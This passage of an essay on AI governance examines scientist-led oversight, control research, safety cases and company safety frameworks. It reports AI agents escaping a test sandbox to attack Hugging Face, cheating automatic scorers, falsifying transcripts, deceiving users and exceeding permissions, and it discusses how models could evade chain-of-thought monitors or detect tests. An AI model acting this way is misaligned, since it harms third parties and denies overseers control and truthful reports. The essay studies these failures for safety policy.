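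Chehadé misclassifies Pugwash. It contributed a great deal to arms control, but states negotiated, signed and enforced the treaties. Government enforcement was essential, and voluntary adoption by companies played no part.

### The internet's engineers

Chehadé's last precedent is the internet, whose protocols he attributes to scientists and inventors led by Vint Cerf. In the 1970s Cerf and Robert Kahn designed TCP/IP, the rules that allow separate networks to exchange data. Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has developed many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may take part, and proposals succeed through broad agreement and working software, which the engineers call "rough consensus and running code". ICANN has coordinated the internet's names and numerical addresses since 1998.

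These organisations governed how computers connect. They left others to handle most of the issues that arise from how people use those connections, including fraud, privacy, harmful content and the power of large companies. The original email protocol did not check who had sent a message. Legislatures later passed laws on spam and data protection, with mixed success.

The engineers could rely on voluntary adoption because a company that ignored TCP/IP couldn't reach anyone. Safety rules give companies the opposite incentive, because a developer that skips a test may get to market sooner. Adoption can take decades even when it is in everyone's interest. The IETF published a replacement for the internet's overcrowded address system in the 1990s, and only about half of Google's users connect through it today.

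Government was also more involved than Chehadé suggests. Cerf worked for the US Defense Department's research agency while developing the protocols, and the department made its network, the forerunner of the internet, switch to TCP/IP in 1983. The federal government supervised some of ICANN's central functions by contract until 2016. The internet's history supports letting engineers write technical standards, but it gives little reason to expect companies to accept costly safeguards unprompted.

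### Two attempts that went badly

Chehadé picks cases that people remember as successes. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, looks at a wider range of outcomes in nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph. It finds that scientists and technologists never held "unilateral sway" over how societies assessed, used or governed any of the three.

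In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. Many refused because they wanted the credit. He then proposed that journals register new papers but withhold the sensitive ones, and some agreed. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov noticed that American papers on fission were disappearing and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, so he and his colleagues pressed Moscow harder to take the subject seriously. A rival could similarly learn where to look from a voluntary pause among AI researchers.

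Scientists repeatedly questioned the polygraph, but it spread anyway, and their criticism had very little effect outside the courts. American judges mostly excluded polygraph evidence, with help from a 1922 murder case that led to a rule admitting only methods the scientific community generally accepted. Employers had no such rule, and by 1983 they were giving more than a million tests a year to screen staff, even though a congressional research office had found little evidence that the tests worked.

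The essay concludes that self-policing isn't enough, that oversight must include people outside the research community, and that researchers and outsiders should both review the rules regularly. Three American cases can't establish a general pattern, but when Pugwash and the internet are also considered, it is hard to name any technology that scientists governed on their own.

### What AI scientists themselves ask for

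Another problem with the strong form is that the best-known AI scientists calling for action do not want to lead. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for both research funding and binding governance. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, with 25 authors from several countries, including China and the United States.

Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Some of that money would go towards making models reliable and honest. The rest would pay for things regulators need, such as better capability evaluations and methods of assessing risk. They admitted they did not know whether technical work could solve the fundamental problems in time. If it could not,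 they wrote, society would need extreme governance measures to stop competitors from cutting corners.

Under the paper's plan, the developer has to prove that its system is safe enough, usually through a safety case. Governments set the limit on risk, hire experts to check the argument and hold the company liable if its claims prove false. For exceptionally capable systems, governments must be ready to license development or halt it. Voluntary commitments have a role only until regulations are complete. Stuart Russell, a co-author, said that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). The same release compares the annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), $10 million, with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

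Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to address the pacing problem. Legislators would pass strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically once models reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. This is a clever way to legislate under uncertainty, but it works only if somebody notices that a model has reached those capabilities. Evaluations can miss dangerous abilities, so Bengio and colleagues call for large safety margins.

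Several of the same people met in Venice in September 2024 for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The meeting focused on enforcing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), from the organisers. The red lines, drawn up at an earlier meeting in Beijing, include AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its makers.

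Gardels reproduces the three recommendations in the Venice statement. States should create an international body that ensures they all adopt minimum precautions, such as a register of models. Developers should have to show their national authorities that they will not cross the red lines. Governments, philanthropists and companies should fund independent research, eventually with a sum equal to a third of spending on AI research and development. Part of this money would go to techniques that let states check each other's claims without exposing secrets, much as the seismic stations were supposed to.

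Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, summarised the second recommendation as a safety pledge by developers. Under the stricter wording of the statement itself, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case for any model above an early-warning threshold before it is trained further or deployed. That would give scientists a real veto, but their authority would come from the state.

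The most recent appeal, an open letter of 13 October 2026, followed the summer's escapes from test environments. CNA reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking skills and keep a register of serious incidents. They want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The signatories say developers should adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments, but argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. David Lie, a professor in Toronto who signed the letter, said it grew out of conversations with AI and security researchers (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Canada's AI minister had already suggested a similar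 body, though it is unclear whether one could work.

The letter resembles Asilomar more than the earlier statements do, because it concerns the physical and digital barriers around a risky experiment. But the biologists mostly expected researchers to police themselves until national authorities had rules ready, whereas the AI scientists asked for outside supervision from the start.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures and does not regard them as evidence of an existential risk. He has long argued that governments should regulate AI products but not research. LeCun may well be right about the causes, but containment standards and incident registers are meant to address engineering failures. Aviation benefits from both, even though aircraft pose no threat to humanity. His view is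 a stronger argument against licensing or halting research, which is hard to justify unless the danger is extreme.

None of these documents is a survey of the profession. People who worry about AI are more likely to sign such letters, and two of the three or four recurring names appear on all of them. But the documents show that Hinton, Chehadé's chosen model for a conference participant, has repeatedly asked for something other than what Chehadé proposes.

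### Mandate and money

A conference of two dozen scientists would have no democratic mandate to set rules for everybody else. Its defenders can reply that legislatures often delegate technical decisions to unelected specialists, such as the drug regulators who decide whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. But a drug regulator's powers come from a statute, which elected representatives can change or repeal. Chehadé's scientists would write their framework first, and legislators would act only if companies failed to follow it. Delegation is therefore a good defence of the weak form, but not of the strong one.

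The more awkward problem is that many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. Even among the *Science* paper's 25 authors, at least five declared ties to technology companies. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan joined it after the paper was written, and three others had founded or led companies. These ties don't seem to have softened the paper, which calls for licences and legal liability that would cost the industry money. The biologists at Asilomar also restricted their own research despite having an interest in it.

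Chehadé would avoid the conflict by choosing people like Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely. But scientists who leave a developer lose access to its newest models, and their advice becomes less informed every year. Independent researchers could keep up if a law gave them access, so scientists who want to lead without depending on the companies need legislators to act first.

### Disagreement and acceptable risk

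Hinton and LeCun know the technology equally well but draw different conclusions from it, so whoever chose the two dozen participants would decide much of the outcome before the conference opened.

Experts can sometimes agree on a procedure when they disagree about the danger. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that participants at Asilomar assessed the risks differently, yet all could accept that higher risks required stronger containment. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases. People who expect AI to remain limited should have little objection to them, because a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe. This is a good argument, but biologists could also settle many of their disputes by experiment, such as by testing whether a strain of bacteria survived outside the laboratory. AI researchers have fewer such experiments, and the results can be misleading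 if a model detects that it is being tested.

Even if everyone agreed on the size of a risk, they could still disagree about whether to accept it. Technical work and value judgements are hard to separate in practice. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it had to choose whether to count cheating as failure, and that choice changed the result enormously. This is a reason for scientists to publish such choices so that officials can overrule them, but it doesn't justify letting scientists make the other value judgements too. Bengio and colleagues leave it to governments to set the limits on risk.

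Scientists may also make choices without noticing. The Asilomar statement covers laboratory hazards in detail but does not discuss biological weapons, who would own the new techniques or whether anyone should alter human genes. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, opened the city's hearing on DNA research by telling the audience that no person or group had a monopoly on the interests at stake.

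Whoever sets the limit for AI will also need a way to keep a model within it. The biologists could offer Cambridge, Massachusetts, specific cabinets, air locks and weakened bacteria for each level of risk, but the scientists in Venice wrote that they had "not yet developed the necessary science" to control advanced AI.

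## How far research on controlling AI has come

Since the Venice meeting in 2024, researchers have become much better at correcting faults they know how to measure, but they are still poor at predicting which faults a new model will have. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered several such faults in a way that harmed another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It reduced their usual safeguards because a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about its abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

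Agents working on these tasks left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

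Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. METR found that many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They had also misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly. The company conceded that the incident "should never have occurred". It had software that monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but had not run it on these evaluations. It had also left off protections that it applies when customers use the models. An internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people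 who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

METR's account is only partly independent. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact confidential material. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. METR admits it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

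Afterwards OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. Ordinary safeguards therefore help a great deal, but a developer has to remove some of them to find out what a model can do, so the model may be most dangerous during testing.

### Alignment training

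Alignment training uses examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or tasks with an automatic grader. The developer adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred behaviour more likely. This changes the model's tendencies, but it does not produce a list of rules that an inspector could read or guarantee that the new tendencies will persist in unfamiliar situations.

The usual failure is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. Training reinforced the cheating because it earned high scores.

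*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research. The study, which came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals).

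For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip to retrain a small open model. The agents then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 1, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

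A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved the model on every benchmark. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

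For the human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison.

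A problem counted as "mitigated" can also be far from fixed. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the samples were too small for these drops to count as damage in the capability check. Claude models also reviewed the agents' code, carried out the behavioural audits and judged the results, so any blind spot they share could have affected the whole experiment.

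The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

Their most interesting experiment used a weaker model to train a stronger one, much as people may one day have to align systems more capable than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. That is close to the released version's 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (156 and 158). A superintelligent model would presumably be much further ahead of whatever was training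 it.

All these methods need a benchmark for the failure in question, and developers keep finding failures for which they have none. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models in September, it said that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe and that it could not find a single root cause. It has since added a test in which the assigned task has no permitted solution.

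A new version of a model can also behave worse than the last. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more than its predecessor and was more inclined to exceed its permissions, according to an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In this case, OpenAI caught the problem in internal tests and did not release the model.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour that tests reveal. It studies a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. Researchers might record activations during thousands of honest and dishonest answers, then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish between them. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

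More ambitious work traces the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the calculation, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. That explanation was plausible but wrong, which is a good reason to examine a model's internal workings as well as asking it questions.

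However, the researchers got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Probes detect patterns that resemble their training examples, so a probe trained on lies about facts may miss a misleading omission. A probe's flag shows that a pattern is present, but doesn't prove that the pattern caused the behaviour.

Developers nonetheless find probes useful as alarms. OpenAI's monitoring system uses classifiers that check a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains. Such an alarm can help stop a particular action, but nobody can yet use interpretability to certify that a frontier model has no dangerous tendencies.

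### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, gives developers unusually convenient evidence. A second model reads this text alongside the record of the first model's actions and sends an alert if it finds, for example, an intention to cheat.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It says the system it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the test somewhat favored the system because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve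 its monitors.

False alarms are a problem even for a good monitor. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine of them. If it also flags one in every thousand harmless actions, staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. They would have to review 42 an hour around the clock, and might soon start dismissing alerts too quickly. Automated investigators reduce this burden, but the system's safety then depends partly on their judgement.

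A monitor's reliability also depends on the text it reads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Models do not always write down what influenced them. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints to the answers of test questions, and when the model used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. A July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations concerns the internal states that a model can put into words. A monitor that reads only text cannot detect the states that a model cannot put into words.

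OpenAI's CoT-Control study found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which makes it harder for them to hide misconduct from a monitor. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. Developers can also inadvertently make monitoring less reliable. If they penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may stop writing them down and continue to misbehave, so they have to avoid training the model until the alerts stop.

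### Containment during testing

Containment limits what a model can reach, so it can work even if alignment training has failed and nobody understands the model's reasoning. The developer decides which files, tools and network connections a task requires and runs the model in a sandbox, which blocks everything else. If the sandbox works, a misbehaving model can damage only what is inside it.

Sandboxes fail when they contain flaws their builders don't know about. Ordinary software has the same weakness, but an AI in a sandbox may be better at finding flaws than the people who built the sandbox. OpenAI had tested the environment that its agents left in July. By November, it had concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access. It now isolates whole clusters of computers and has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers continuously.

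These attacks are useful, but a failed attack shows only that today's models could not get out. Even after the July incident, an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions in September and queried a public chatbot. Containment also becomes less practical once people want to use a model, because an agent that answers emails or repairs a company's software needs access to those emails or that software. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and other controls at that stage.

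Developers combine these methods, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Joint failure is much more likely when the failures have a common cause. A very capable model might defeat several safeguards at once, or a manager in a hurry might switch several off. In July, OpenAI's monitors could not make up for a faulty sandbox because they were not running.

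### Safety cases

A safety case is a document in which a developer must explain how its safeguards fit together. It draws on everything the developer knows about the system and its safeguards, and a reviewer can challenge it. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). British law has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988.

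On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Bu Shuqing describes the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report to identify weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

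In an invented example of such an argument, a developer wants an agent to carry out 10,000 software repairs over the next month. The developer claims that the agent is very unlikely to cause serious damage through an unauthorised action, and supports this with three smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts an unauthorised action | No attempts in 3,000 test tasks | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |
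| The monitor catches most attempts | It flagged 285 of 300 attempts that a red team staged | Real attempts may look different |
| A missed attempt can't do serious damage | The agent works on a copy of the code without internet access, and a person approves every change | The sandbox may have an unknown flaw, or the person may approve harmful code |

The 3/*n* rule given earlier puts the rate of attempts below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so the developer should allow for up to 10 attempts in 10,000 repairs. The monitor missed 5% of the staged attempts, but with only 300 trials its true miss rate could plausibly be about 8%. Ten attempts at that rate would give 0.8 misses, so a cautious developer should allow for the monitor missing about one attempt during the month. The argument then depends heavily on the third claim, which has not been quantified.

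Suppose the dissenting report points out that every test task had a solution. The agents at OpenAI went wrong mostly on tasks they could not solve, so the report recommends a test on 200 impossible tasks. The agent attempts something unauthorised in four of them, a rate of 2%. If a tenth of the month's 10,000 repairs are impossible, these alone would produce about 20 unauthorised attempts, and the monitor might miss one or two.

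The developer could now train the agent to stop and report an impossible task, or restrict it to repairs that a programmer has already judged feasible. Either change would improve the case but leave the doubt about the sandbox. Someone with the authority must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Writing a safety case is worthwhile because it shows people where their argument is weak, but only if they want to find out. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption among those responsible that the aircraft was safe anyway. A frontier AI developer with a launch date has a similar temptation to assume its system is safe and treat the safety case as paperwork.

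The dissenting report and the vetoes are sensible protections against this, although the people who write and review the case are all OpenAI employees. The blogger thezvi doubts the proposal would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would be far better than current practice, and both judgements seem fair. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was delaying models that did not meet its standards.

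### The claim that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks advanced AI can never be fully controlled. In a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*, he argues that people already cannot fully understand how AI systems work or predict what they will do, and that both will get harder as the systems become more intelligent. If people can't predict what a system will do, they can't be sure of controlling it.

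Yampolskiy also offers a paradox about complete obedience. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it fails to obey whether or not it follows the order. This proves that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but engineers can accept that, just as they accept lifts that don't move when overloaded.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, implies that no procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it will ever do some particular forbidden thing. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2021 to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. However, a developer does not need to judge every possible program. It can build one that it knows how to check and refuse to run the others, but nobody knows how to check today's frontier models.

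In the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* a few years ago, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt drew on Yampolskiy's work to argue that safety research does harm. He argued that every safeguard has holes and a superintelligent system would exploit even the smallest, so safety research only encourages developers to continue in the belief that somebody will find a solution in time. He wanted a global pause in frontier development. Yampolskiy was less dismissive of the research and told Hunt that it might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%.

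Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, answered Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Engineers normally think this way. When they design a bridge, they estimate the loads, add a margin and accept a small, stated risk rather than prove that it will never fall. This approach is sometimes called bounded assurance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

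The size of the bound then matters, because a society might reasonably accept a very small risk of catastrophe and refuse a larger one. If a system has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An annual risk of one in 1,000 amounts to 9.5% over a century, while one in a million amounts to about 0.01%.

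Leike's reply is convincing for systems whose failures we can recover from. Engineers made bridges and aircraft reliable partly by studying collapses and crashes, and OpenAI learned a great deal from the July attack because the damage was limited. A failure of superintelligence might leave no chance to learn from it. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes a warning from Henry Kissinger and his co-authors against relying on trial and error when there is only one trial. Yampolskiy has not shown that an acceptable bound is impossible, but nobody has produced one.

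### Prohibition until control is possible

The case for a ban needs only the weaker premise that nobody can control superintelligence yet. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, relies on this premise in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, writing that there is "no technical means in sight" for people to control AI more intelligent than themselves. He wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. The statement he signed calls for the prohibition to last until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely.

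The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes how a ban might work in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He proposes limits on computation, because large clusters of specialised chips are expensive, scarce and relatively easy to count. No model could use more than 10^27 operations in total, ten times the threshold in the American state laws, and none could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. Features built into the chips could help verify compliance. The United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

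Aguirre would hold companies strictly liable for models below the caps that have the most dangerous combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company with a good safety case could escape this liability, and regulators would grant licences based partly on such cases.

Aguirre concedes that better algorithms might require lower caps or make computation a poor measure altogether, so his ban would become outdated, as every compute threshold does. Rival states would also find it very hard to verify each other's compliance. But his plan answers Hunt's complaint about safety research, because licensing needs tests and safeguards, and the ban can't end until scientists have done enough research to agree on safety.

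### Who pays for control research

Economists would expect companies to spend too little on this science. Much of it is a public good, meaning that others can benefit without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. Suppose a new monitoring method costs one developer $50 million to invent and saves ten developers, including the inventor, $10 million each in avoided accidents. The total savings are $100 million, twice the cost, but the inventor loses $40 million and so has no commercial reason to begin. The public would also be safer, but the company earns nothing from that benefit.

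Competition discourages work on controlling AI. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham argues that developers believe they are in a race, so they see resources spent on controllability as taken away from capabilities. A developer that slows down could lose a prize it thinks is worth trillions of dollars. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs is a noticeable handicap if competitors do without it.

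Customers dislike agents that deceive them or exceed their instructions, so companies have good commercial reasons to fix those faults. They have much less reason to pay for tests that their competitors can also use, safeguards on models that never reach a customer, or control research on systems that do not exist yet.

AI safety research appears to be a small field. Goldstein puts the number of researchers at about 1,100 worldwide, while Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of people should be working on AI safety and biosafety. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent research. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, this would pay for 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 people for a year, if none of it went to computing. METR's six-day investigation used about $400,000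 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

Goldstein proposes that the leading companies jointly fund an independent research platform, with salaries that match the industry's best. Joint funding would address the public-good problem, since no company would pay alone for research that all of them use. He calls the idea a long shot. The companies could also stop paying if the research produced unwelcome results.

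Governments can fund work that no company has a reason to finance. In June 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge, a programme run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Dillingham, it focuses on interpretability, control and resistance to adversarial attacks. He thinks it should be much larger and endorses a colleague's call for investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

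More money would help some lines of research more than others. Automated researchers at $4 an hour may soon make it cheap to correct faults that good benchmarks can measure. Finding unknown faults and building tests for them still takes skilled people with access to frontier models, so public programmes would do well to start with that work.

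## Industry self-governance: company frameworks, pauses and pledges

While that work is unfinished, developers mostly decide for themselves which test results should delay a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would decide. California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers but lets the developers choose most of the content.

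### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out in advance how it will respond to test results. The developer picks a danger, such as cyberattacks, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Evaluators test each new model against this threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer has to put certain safeguards in place, and someone senior decides whether they are good enough for the model to be released.

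The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. OpenAI may develop a model that reaches High, but promises not to deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards, and top management makes the final decision.

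The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently minimized". It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, although the company would have to publicly admit doing so.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, was Critical. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, and *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why.

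A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for publicly known flaws, but it may have read about those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and found a way to gain full control of the operating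 system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI could have argued for the lower classification, because the first condition refers to "many" systems and a browser and an operating system are only two. It chose the higher classification, which required it to do more.

The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten independent disguises would still have about a six in ten chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that check for abuse and restricts high-risk accounts more tightly.

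OpenAI built traps based on the Hugging Face incident to see what a model might do on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Outsiders cannot tell whether Astra had learned to respect limits or to recognise a trap.

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. It reserved the most advanced hacking work for a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

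The framework did affect what OpenAI did, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were adequate without needing any outsider's agreement. It also rewrote its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). The revision added stronger monitoring and security, but OpenAI could also loosen its rules within weeks.

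### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work on safety grounds several times that year.

| Date | Company | What it stopped | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some frontier training, for two weeks | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls, and a large one restarted on 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Work resumed with new safeguards |
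| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI said it would resume when confident in additional safeguards |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic planned to start in January |

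OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's greater caution in August to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. A broader pause in September followed the escape in which an agent queried a public chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

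OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive item in the table. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Commercial pressure is strongest when a model is nearly finished and has a launch date, but OpenAI still acted on the result of an internal test.

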